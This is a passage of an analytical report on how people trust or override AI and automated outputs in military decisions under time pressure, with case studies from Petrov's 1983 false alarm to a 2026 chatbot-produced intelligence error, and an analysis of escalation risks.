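People with more than one AI adviser also have to work out which to doubt. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had 26 people command a carrier group with five aircraft in a naval game. Every minute, one AI recommended how many aircraft to use for defence and another recommended how many to use for attack. Each adviser received information only about its own part of the battle. Players had 30 seconds to decide while the game continued,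 and learned their final score only at the end.

The defensive adviser tended to send aircraft out immediately and in a batch, although players scored best when they sent them late and a few at a time. After a bad game, many players noticed that something was wrong, but they delayed their attacks and left their defence roughly as it was, even though the defence mattered more. All the players had the same 30 seconds, so the experiment cannot show how much the deadline contributed to this mistake. It does suggest that operators won't necessarily learn from failure which output to distrust.

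### Silence, delay and referral

Deadlines may also keep people from voicing doubts. An objection takes up time that everyone else in the room wants, and a vague unease about a radar track is easy to keep to oneself. Direct evidence is scarce, but one military experiment is relevant. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy acted as drone operators. They had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without AI advice.

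The researchers reported that the deadline did not affect how often participants attacked. But participants felt slightly less responsible with AI and with less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating fell from 75 without AI to 69 with it, and from 73 with the longer time limit to 71 with the shorter one. Feeling less responsible isn't the same as staying silent, but someone who feels that a decision is less their own has less reason to delay it.

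People who can't check an output sometimes hesitate. Andrew Hill, a professor at the US Army War College, and Dustin Blair, an Army officer, describe an example in *Alien Oracles* (2025), their essay about AI advice to commanders. In a 2024 Carnegie Endowment simulation of a Taiwan crisis, they write, leaders were slow to act on AI recommendations because they stopped to question the system's logic. Whether the delay was a failure depends on whether the recommendations were good.

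Operators may also refer the decision to a superior, which makes sense if the superior has another source of intelligence or can obtain more time. Otherwise, referral uses up minutes and hands the decision to someone who sees even less of the evidence. In an alliance, the question may also have to go through several capitals. When participants in the Belgian experiment didn't answer in time, the computer moved on to the next scenario, but in a crisis, failing to answer is a choice with consequences.

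### What an alarm means

An operator who can't check an alarm can still ask how often alarms of that kind are real. In an invented example, a warning system's crew works in watches, and the chance of an attack during any one watch is 1 in 100,000. The system detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of watches without one. Only about 1 in 100 of its alarms would be real, although the detection and false alarm rates can make an attack seem almost certain.

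In fact it means about a 1 percent chance of one. Over 10 million watches there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99. The other 9,999,900 watches would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms would therefore be real. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

(0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

The system is very accurate, but attacks are so rare that false alarms greatly outnumber real ones. The operator's screen shows the alarm but not the record of watches without an attack, so a hurried operator is likely to ignore that record when judging whether the alarm is real.

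A second alarm from an equally good system would raise the chance of an attack to about 91 percent, provided the two systems make their mistakes independently. If both read the same faulty sensor, the chance stays near 1 percent. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had to make this kind of judgment without the numbers, and he decided that a missile warning was false.

A crisis also changes how likely an attack is before any alarm sounds. If the chance of an attack during a watch rises to 1 in 1,000, a single alarm means about a 50 percent chance of a real attack. Operators are therefore right to take an alarm more seriously when war looks likely. But their conclusion then depends on someone's estimate of how likely war is, and if that estimate comes from fear or rumour, the alarm will seem to confirm it.

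Even a 1 percent chance that an alarm signals a real attack is too high to ignore. At that rate, an operator who dismissed every alarm would be right 99 percent of the time but would miss every attack the system detected.

### When is it worth waiting?

The choice is often between acting now and checking first. Let *p* be the chance that the output is right, *d* the chance that a check catches an error if there is one, *F* the cost of acting on a false output and *D* the cost of delay. If the output is false, checking avoids the cost *F* with probability *d*. If it is right, checking only adds the cost *D*. So checking pays when:

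(1 − *p*) × *d* × *F* > *p* × *D*

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.9, *d* is 0.8, *F* is 100 and *D* is 5. The left side is 8 and the right side is 4.5, so the operator should check. An operator who believes that *p* is 0.97 gets 2.4 and 4.85 instead, and skips the check. The two sides are equal when *p* is about 0.94. If *p* is really 0.9, the operator has trusted the output slightly too much and skipped a check that was worth 3.5 units on average. An operator who trusts the output too little will run checks that aren't worth the delay.

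Time pressure can make it right to skip a check, because delay does more harm and a rushed check catches fewer errors. With the other numbers unchanged and *p* at 0.9, a check that catches fewer than 45 percent of errors isn't worth making. If the operator has no independent evidence and can only keep looking at the same screen, *d* is close to zero and waiting gains nothing, however anxious the operator is. Faster staff work could free up time for real checks, as long as commanders don't use that time to make more decisions.

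For the warning system, where *p* is only about 0.01, the rule strongly favours checking. With *d* still at 0.8, acting at once would make sense only if delay did about 80 times as much harm as responding to a false alarm. A government that fears losing its weapons in a first strike might consider delay very harmful, but its estimate would have to reach that ratio to justify acting at once.

The rule is a simplification. It assumes that a check never discredits a correct output and that delay does no harm when the output is false. It compares only acting now with checking first, and ignores choices such as moving forces to safety or putting them on alert, which may reduce the harm from delay. It treats that harm as fixed, although a target may be effectively lost after ten minutes, so that waiting another ten makes no difference. *F* has to include how the adversary will respond, which nobody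 knows. The rule also can't correct a bad estimate of *p*, and misplaced trust does its damage by distorting that estimate.

### Recommendations that nobody understands

A recommended strategy is harder to judge than a claim about the world, such as whether an attack is under way. Hill and Blair argue that the more creative an AI's recommendation is, the less a commander will understand it. Their best-known example is the program AlphaGo's thirty-seventh move in a game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake but which turned out to be pivotal. A commander who rejects such moves may lose to an enemy who accepts them, but accepting them means acting on trust. In their view, asking for an explanation won't help much, because an AI's stated reasons may be made up and nobody has time to check them in battle.

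The argument persuasively explains why good plans might look strange, but bad plans can too. Suppose 10 of an AI's 1,000 recommendations are strange because they are brilliant and 40 because they are wrong. One in five strange recommendations is then brilliant. The real proportions are unknown, and war makes them hard to learn. AlphaGo could play itself over and over under fixed rules with a clear winner, while a crisis happens once, with an opponent whose aims are uncertain.

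A commander can check parts of an AI's plan without understanding how the AI found it. Hill and Blair compare the problem to General Sherman's doubts in 1863 about Grant's plan to leave his supply lines and attack Vicksburg from the rear. Sherman could doubt the strategy and still ask whether the army would find enough to eat. A staff can test an AI's plan in the same way, by checking its assumptions about fuel, distance and enemy positions, and by asking what happens if the plan fails. They usually can't check its prediction of how the enemy will react, which may matter most in a crisis.

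Explanations may also be more useful under time pressure than Hill and Blair allow. Tatasciore et al. (2024) found that people used automated advice more accurately, and made correct decisions faster, when the system showed more of its reasoning. In another experiment, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission (*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*). Showing the reasoning improved their decisions but didn't cancel the harm from the shorter deadline. Choosing a vehicle is much simpler than choosing a strategy, so these results apply more to routine advice than to anything like AlphaGo's move.

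Hill and Blair propose having several independently developed AIs work on the same problem. If they agree, the recommendation goes to the commander, and if they disagree, people investigate. The idea comes from artillery, where crews fire only when separate calculations match. This could catch many ordinary errors, provided the systems don't share training data or sensors. But it fits poorly with the problem Hill and Blair set out to solve, because other AIs may well not produce the same brilliant and unusual plan, so the most original recommendations would be among the most likely to fail the test. It would work better if the other systems looked for flaws in the plan instead of having to come up with it themselves.

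### Is last-minute review the weakest safeguard?

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues in a Modern War Institute essay that last-minute human overrides are the least trustworthy way to correct an AI's errors. He says the person has the same incomplete information as the system, is less able to process it, and is also stressed and tired. His argument counts against the common proposal to have a person approve each use of force.

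His example is a white van that matches a vague report of a threat. He argues that if an operator can tell a dangerous van from a harmless one by its movements, engineers could in principle build those cues into a model. If the situation is too new for the model, he sees no reason to expect a frightened person with seconds to decide to do better. Before the system is in use, doctrine and law should set how many missed threats to accept in order to spare civilians. Operators should watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a drift in the pattern of its strikes, and step in then. Responsibility would also extend to the system's designers and buyers, with the distinctions military law already makes between honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing.

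Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, takes the opposite position on individual decisions. He wants procedures that require humans to verify lethal actions, especially where civilians are likely to die, and independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. Mysyshyn's objection to the approval button also applies to this proposal, because requiring reviewers to verify an action doesn't give them the time or evidence to do so.

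Santoro's argument is strongest when the reviewer has almost no chance of catching an error. It is weaker when the reviewer has information the system lacks, such as a patrol's recent radio report that the van belongs to a local baker. Swaroop and colleagues' results also count against dismissing hurried reviewers in general. Even under time pressure, the half of their participants who followed bad advice less often scored higher than both the AI alone and people without AI. However, participants had most of a minute for each puzzle and all the evidence on the screen, which is more than many operators will have.

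Santoro's reply to the problem of novelty also leaves out the option of holding fire. A person who understands a new situation no better than the machine may still recognise that it is new and wait. Designers could program a system to do the same, but only if it can detect situations it cannot handle. Rules set in advance have a further weakness in a crisis, because the consequences of a mistaken strike can change overnight. Hitting the same van by mistake may do far more harm on the morning that two governments are due to agree a ceasefire.

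The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since Santoro objects to last-minute review as the main safeguard but still wants people watching the system. However, people can see a drift in the pattern of strikes only after several strikes, and in a crisis the first mistaken strike may start a war.

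## What have real incidents shown about believing or overriding the machine?

In most of the known incidents, people believed false information from a machine or a database. The official investigation of the USS Vincennes incident doesn't support the usual counterexample, in which the crew rejected a correct identification. In several cases the person who made the final decision never saw the machine's output and relied on a colleague's spoken report or an ordinary-looking document.

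The three older cases involve automation that followed fixed rules, not AI. Two of them are much better documented than anything from 2026, because official investigators published detailed findings.

### Petrov's false alarm, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, screens in a Soviet command bunker south of Moscow showed an American nuclear missile launch, and then four more. The warning came from a new network of satellites designed to detect the flames of rocket engines. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether it was real. A missile would take about half an hour to arrive, and Soviet leaders would need much of that time to decide how to respond. By his own account, Petrov took about five minutes to report a false alarm.

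He explained his reasons in interviews years later. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. He had worked on the warning system as an engineer and knew it was immature. Soviet ground radar, a separate source, had picked up nothing, although missiles would have come into its view only later. Even so, he put the odds that the attack was real at about fifty-fifty. Soviet investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket flames.

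Petrov is the standard example of a person correcting a machine, and his knowledge of the system's weaknesses seems to have helped. But part of his reasoning was a guess about American plans. If the United States had opened a war with a few missiles aimed at Soviet command posts, the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack. No one can say how close the world came to war, because Petrov controlled no weapons, and if he had passed the warning on, his superiors might have waited for radar to confirm it.

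### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About 290 people were on board. The ship's Aegis combat system combined data from radar and other sensors. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), and his team used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct second by second what Aegis had shown.

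Aegis showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor. It was transmitting an identification code that airliners use, though military aircraft can send it too. The crew came to believe the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them.

The belief that the airliner was an F-14 began with an operator at a separate identification display. He selected the airliner as it took off, but the device's range setting did not follow the aircraft automatically, so for almost 90 seconds it kept interrogating the area around the airport. It picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and the operator attributed it to the airliner. The ship had intelligence linking that code to Iranian F-14s. One officer suggested the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the control room disputed the F-14 label.

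In the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, a petty officer began calling out that the aircraft was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. Fogarty thought the petty officer might have confused the altitude with the range, which really was falling. Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led him to fit the data to the attack he expected. The senior air-defence officer could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but he passed the report to the captain. He told the investigators that he "had no reason to doubt them".

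Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection of the airliner and the decision to fire. Will Rogers, the captain of the Vincennes, knew of a possible air threat for about four of those minutes, and the gunboats took up most of his attention. He had said he would engage at 20 miles, but he held his fire at that range. The ship sent repeated radio warnings, but the airliner's pilots were busy with the climb and probably weren't listening to the emergency frequency. Rogers had less than a minute for his final decision. The admiral commanding the task force had agreed to the engagement on condition that the ship warned the aircraft first, but without a live data link he couldn't check what the ship told him.

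This report earlier used the Vincennes as an example of under-reliance, based on the claim by Kahn and colleagues that the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis. An article from the Stanley Center, a US policy organisation, claims instead that Aegis wrongly identified the airliner as a fighter. The investigation supports neither claim. Aegis supplied correct data about altitude and codes, but the crew made the identification. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that nobody had ever promised that Aegis could tell one type of aircraft from another, and that people still had to make that judgment.

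The crew neglected correct data, but not because they distrusted the machine. Nobody looked at the altitude and decided that Aegis was wrong. Rogers had only spoken reports of the altitude, since the large screens he used couldn't show it in real time. If anything, the mistake began with too much trust in a machine, when an operator accepted a reading that belonged to another aircraft.

The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about whether the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had used Aegis data alone. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report that the aircraft was diving might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because a climbing aircraft could still attack, and this one was heading for the ship and had not answered warnings. Aegis had no information that proved the aircraft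 was civilian, so Rogers would have faced a difficult decision even with correct numbers.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Army crews used Patriot missiles to protect troops from Iraqi ballistic missiles. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when one crew's radar display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them.

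The crew believed the symbol and had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). They sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

The British board of inquiry found many contributing causes. The Patriot software identified anti-radiation missiles using broad criteria, drawn from such missiles around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Part of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew couldn't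 see the wider air picture. If they had waited to fire, the Tornado's path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it.

The crew's IFF query could do little to verify that the target was hostile, because the software had already counted the lack of an IFF reply as a sign that it was. The target's transmitter was broken, so the second missing reply gave the crew no new information.

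On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, FlightGlobal reported. The system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Army investigators found that automation bias was widespread among Patriot units at the time and described a culture of "trusting the system without question", according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper on automation and nuclear risk.

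The Army had taught Patriot crews to trust the system. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, when people can't keep up. In Iraq, however, the crews faced nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. The crew that fired on the Tornado complied with the rules of engagement. Holding fire would have meant going against their training, with a minute left and their own lives apparently at risk. "Automation bias" is a fair description of how the Army used Patriot, but less so of these soldiers.

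The same kind of mistake happened again in December 2024, when the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that its crew mistook for a Houthi cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

### The Chinese ship, 2026

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a September 2026 CNN article based on four anonymous sources, describes an episode from that spring, during the US war with Iran. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and produced the false finding that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, which the analyst evidently believed.

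The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format seems to have made the analysis look like conventional intelligence work. Commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war".

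The military has not published an investigation. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN didn't say where the ship was headed. The public accounts also omit which chatbot was used, how long the commanders had, and what prompted officials to take a second look. It is therefore unclear whether a required review caught the error, though very late, or the military was lucky that someone happened to be curious.

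Press accounts differ on who found the mistake. Most credit officials who re-examined the report. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a Special Operations Command analyst, but later says the same analyst had used the chatbot. The article may have confused the person who made the error with the people who caught it.

The cause of the chatbot's error is just as unclear. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls it a hallucination, meaning the model made something up. That is plausible, but the chatbot might also have misread an ambiguous cargo entry or repeated a mistake in one of its sources, or the analyst might have asked a leading question. The claim that the error "almost started a war" is one person's opinion about what China would have done.

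If CNN's sources are right, the analyst accepted a wrong AI output. The commanders apparently didn't know that an AI had reached the conclusion, so they gave the report the trust they would normally give to an analyst's work. That isn't automation bias in the usual sense. Knowing exactly how far to trust a chatbot wouldn't have protected them, because they had no indication that one was involved.

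CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before but did not say how many. They also said that the military has no standard, joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target identification.

### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel launched their first strikes of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a small Iranian city, and killed more than 160 people, many of them children. The Washington Post (2026) reported that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States at fault and that the cause was probably an intelligence error. Reuters (2026), citing two sources, reported that the military may have used outdated targeting data.

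The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but a wall went up between them sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images reported by Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had a website and was active on social media. The planners seem to have believed they were striking part of the base, although the wall had been visible in satellite images for about ten years. How long they spent on this target is not public.

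The Minab school strike involved two separate failures. The record was outdated, and people trusted it enough to act on it without checking. They seem to have had reason to check. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN in July that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military also missed a note marking the building as a school.

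Sources offer competing explanations for the missing check. The New York Times (2026) reports that Iran's navy had long been a lower priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency than its missiles, which could explain why nobody had updated the record. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that nothing excuses a command for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that US forces had in recent years used several intelligence sources and specialist teams to avoid such mistakes, and suggests that this process may have failed.

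It has not been established whether an AI output played any part in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether it had used the Maven Smart System to identify the school. The New York Times reported that investigators looked into whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame, and that Claude, the language model in Maven, helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, a legal analysis, cites New York Times reporting that the attack did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-based tools. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role.

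On this evidence, Minab is a case of misplaced trust in a database and shouldn't be counted as a known AI failure. AI could still have contributed indirectly, by producing targets faster than people could check them. It could also have made an old record look current, since an item on a digital map doesn't necessarily show the age of the intelligence behind it. Both are possibilities for investigators to examine, and in July campaigners were still calling on Washington to release its findings.

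### Lavender

The Israeli army reportedly used Lavender, the system mentioned earlier, routinely over many weeks. In April 2024, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described it to the journalist Yuval Abraham, who published their account in the outlets +972 and Local Call. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. According to them, the army checked a sample, found the system right about 90 percent of the time and then let officers adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence. They said officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

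If those figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. Checking their sex would have caught few of them, because a man who shares a militant's name or has acquired his old phone would pass the check. In the earlier rule for when checking is worthwhile, this means that *d*, the chance that a check catches an error, was close to zero. Spending two minutes on the same check would not have made it much more useful.

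The Israeli military denies this account. It says that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that it doesn't use AI to identify militants, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that targets were approved in seconds are probably incorrect.

The accounts may partly describe different steps. One officer may have spent twenty seconds looking at a name, while the whole process leading to a strike took far longer. That would be reassuring only if someone at a later step checked who the person was, instead of assuming the first officer had. Outsiders can't settle this without the system's logs.

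The reluctance to follow AI in the Israeli experiment doesn't disprove the officers' account, which, if accurate, describes an army's policy more than individual attitudes.

### What the cases have in common

Leaving Lavender aside, there was evidence against the false belief in every case before anyone acted, although the Patriot crew could not easily have obtained it.

| | Time to decide | Evidence against the false belief | Did it change the decision? |
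|---|---|---|---|
| **Petrov** | Minutes | Too few missiles, nothing on radar | Yes |
| **Vincennes** | Under four minutes for the captain, with less than one at the end | Altitude readings on the crew's consoles | No |
| **Patriot (Tornado)** | About one minute | The wider air picture, held by other units | No |
| **Chinese ship** | Unknown | The intelligence underlying the report | Yes, after aircraft had taken off |
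| **Minab** | Unknown | Satellite images, the school's website | No |

This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because investigators need contrary evidence to establish that somebody made a mistake, so errors that leave none rarely become known. But the table does suggest that deadlines are only part of the problem. The Patriot crew could not have found out much in a minute, but at Minab the contrary evidence was years old, and a longer final countdown would have helped only if somebody had used the time to look for it.

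Greater scepticism towards machines would have had mixed results in these incidents. It might have stopped the analyst who used the chatbot. It would not have corrected the Vincennes crew's error about the aircraft's altitude, because they needed to pay more attention to Aegis and less to one another. A sceptical Patriot crew would have had reason to wait, but their procedure would still have been to fire.

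The false beliefs were also plausible. The Vincennes had received warnings of a possible Iranian attack over the July 4 weekend, and Iranian F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. The building in Minab was next to a military base. Expectations like these are useful evidence, and Petrov's expectation about the size of an attack helped him reach the right answer. They become dangerous when people use them to interpret a new report and then count that report as confirmation. For instance, three other Vincennes crew members supported the claim that the airliner was descending, but the investigators couldn't tell whether they had reached that view independently.

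### Why incidents don't give a rate of error

The Patriot case is unusual because outsiders have some idea how many chances the system had to go wrong. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 coalition flights. They also engaged nine Iraqi missiles, so two of the eleven targets they fired on, or 18 percent, were friendly. Both rates are correct, though the first makes the system seem far safer. Neither measures how often crews accepted a wrong label, because nobody has published how many wrong labels crews noticed in time.

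For the other cases, there isn't even a total from which to calculate a failure rate. A wrong output that leads to a shootdown leaves wreckage and prompts an inquiry, but when an operator correctly follows a correct output, the event is too routine to attract attention. Even a dramatic success can stay hidden. The public learned of Petrov's decision only in the 1990s, when his former commander described it in his memoirs.

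Wrongly rejected outputs are especially hard to detect. If an image analyst deletes a correct detection of a missile launcher and the launcher drives away, the analyst may never learn of the mistake. Suppose operators accept 100 wrong outputs and reject 100 right ones, and half of the first group but only one in fifty of the second become public. The public would hear of 50 cases of over-reliance and two of under-reliance, although the two errors were equally common. The shortage of good examples of algorithm aversion in war is therefore weak evidence that it is rare. Some over-reliance also stays hidden, because an army that kills the wrong man may continue to list him as a militant.

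The incidents that do become public may look different once investigators have finished. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Crowe's first statements about the Vincennes with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said the airliner was diving, outside its usual corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour, but Fogarty found that it was climbing, inside the corridor and flying slower than that. Witnesses' memories were no more reliable. One crew member remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet, but the tapes showed it at that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the wreckage was falling.

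Blame can also shift between people and machines. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, traces both the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns to software decisions made long before the fighting. It also describes the 2017 collision of the USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. The Navy initially blamed the crew, and later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software. The public information about the Chinese ship and Minab resembles the Navy's initial account more than the later investigations.

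Calculating how often operators wrongly believe or override a machine would require a record of every output, whether it was right and what the operator did with it, including uneventful cases. Armed forces already hold some of this information, such as image analysts' decisions to accept or reject Maven's detections. If the Pentagon also checked a random sample of those detections against independent evidence, it could estimate how often analysts accept false detections and reject correct ones, though only for that task.

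## By what routes could trust in AI outputs raise or lower the risk of escalation?

Nobody has documented a war that began because someone trusted an AI output, so arguments about escalation mostly concern what could happen. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, finds plausible arguments on both sides and too little evidence to choose between them. But each argument describes a chain of events, so we can ask what would have to be true for one step to lead to the next.

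### Acting on a false warning

The most familiar route starts when a system misidentifies something harmless as an attack. An operator believes the warning and passes it on, and leaders put forces on alert or strike before anyone finds the error. The adversary sees this and moves its own forces, which makes the false warning look true.

AI could make the early steps more likely. Horowitz says developers would have to train a warning system on simulated attacks, for lack of real ones, and that an adversary or a third party might hack or deceive it. A government that trusted the system completely might also cut its watch officers, leaving nobody in Petrov's position. But in a podcast interview, Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, Horowitz said that human watch officers also have to learn from simulated attacks, and that they get tired.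 The AI's error rate therefore means little unless it is compared with theirs.

A false warning is most dangerous when leaders think they must respond before they can confirm it. If they can wait for data from another sensor, or for the first impact, most false warnings will not lead to escalation.

### Moving faster than diplomacy

A crisis can escalate even when the AI output is correct. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 roundtable of more than 60 specialists. One panellist argued that slow responses can calm a nuclear crisis because they leave time for diplomacy and other human contact.

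Suppose two governments need six hours to exchange a message and a reply, and a military staff needs twelve hours to prepare a strike. The reply arrives in time to stop the strike. If AI cuts the preparation to two hours, the strike can begin four hours before the reply arrives, even if every output is correct and every operator's trust is well calibrated.

The adversary may then shorten its own procedures. Horowitz thinks fast conventional wars could push governments towards launch on warning, in which a country fires its missiles before the incoming ones land, and pre-delegation, in which leaders authorise lower-level commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. A state that expects to lose within hours may doubt that its leaders will have time to decide carefully.

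A staff that can prepare a strike in two hours with AI can still wait another ten before launching it. AI leaves less time for diplomacy only if leaders act sooner because of it, and they are more likely to do so if they think the adversary won't wait.

### Overconfidence in a predicted outcome

If an AI system predicts that a strike will succeed or that the adversary will back down, leaders may be tempted to take a risk they would otherwise avoid. The temptation is most dangerous with nuclear weapons. Some countries keep theirs on mobile launchers and submarines so that enough will survive an attack to retaliate, and AI could help an attacker find them by combining data from drones and other sensors.

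Suppose an adversary has 50 mobile launchers, and an AI has a 95 percent chance of locating each one, independently of the others. Even if every strike on a located launcher succeeds, the chance of destroying all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. On average, two or three would survive. A leader who believed the AI had a 99 percent chance of locating each launcher would think the chance of destroying them all was about 60 percent. Overestimating the AI by four percentage points would make a reckless attack seem more likely than not to succeed.

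Horowitz doubts that such an attack is practical. The attacker would have to track every launcher at once across a large country, and the launchers could move before the weapons arrived. Underwater drones would struggle to follow submarines, because they have limited power and communicate poorly. But if the adversary's leaders believe that AI has exposed their launchers, they may fire first to avoid losing them, even if the attacker knows that its system isn't good enough.

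An adversary can also make forecasts of its behaviour less reliable. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* points out that once AI becomes good at predicting the solution to a problem, a clever adversary will try to change the problem. Leaders have also started wars out of false confidence without using computers. An optimistic forecast raises the risk of escalation only if it changes what leaders decide, and some will use it to justify what they already wanted to do.

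### Was it a person or a machine?

When a military drone crosses a border, the government on the other side has to work out whether a leader ordered the flight, an officer made a mistake or software set the route. That government may treat an accident as a threat, or dismiss a deliberate test of its defences as a glitch.

Learning that an AI system caused an incident may not make a government less likely to escalate. An article in Just Security cites research suggesting that national security experts are more inclined to escalate after an error by an AI-directed system than after a human error, such as accidentally shooting down an aircraft. They may want to punish the rival for letting a machine make a lethal decision. A government could also falsely blame its software, so an adversary has little reason to accept that explanation without evidence.

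Governments also have to guess how the other side's software will classify their moves. In the crisis games that CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes, players wanted to increase surveillance of a rival but worried that its AI-assisted warning systems would wrongly flag this as escalation.

Misreadings like these lead to escalation only if a government acts on its first interpretation. A phone call between leaders may correct the misreading, if they have time for one and believe each other.

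### Ignoring a true warning

Too little trust can also lead to a wider war. Suppose an AI correctly detects preparations for an attack, but leaders dismiss the warning and leave their forces unready. The attacker might have called off the operation if it had seen them prepare, but instead it goes ahead. After the surprise attack, the government has fewer forces and less time, and may feel that only a drastic response will work.

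Horowitz told the Texas National Security Review that senior leaders might disregard good advice from an algorithm because they owe their positions to their own expertise. He thought others might become infatuated with the technology and trust it too much.

The AI may also fail to give a warning. CSIS notes that wars are rare, so an algorithm trained on past events would tend to classify extra surveillance as routine. CSIS offers this as a reason to doubt that AI would mistake a crisis for the start of a war. But the same tendency could make AI miss the start of a real war, and the lack of a warning would reassure an operator who trusts the system.

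Believing a true warning can prevent a war only if the warning comes early enough to be useful and the response deters the attacker. Putting forces on alert can instead convince an undecided adversary that it is about to be attacked.

### How AI could calm a crisis

AI that detects missiles faster could give leaders more time to think. If it confirmed or ruled out a launch in two minutes instead of ten, leaders would have eight more minutes to consult another sensor or call the adversary. Horowitz argues that this extra time could reduce the pressure to respond hastily to a false warning. The benefit depends on how leaders use those minutes, and it disappears if they distrust the AI so much that they make their staff repeat its work.

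AI could also correct people's mistakes. For instance, software that drew attention to the airliner's real altitude might have made the Vincennes crew recheck it, although they would still have had to believe the software over their colleagues.

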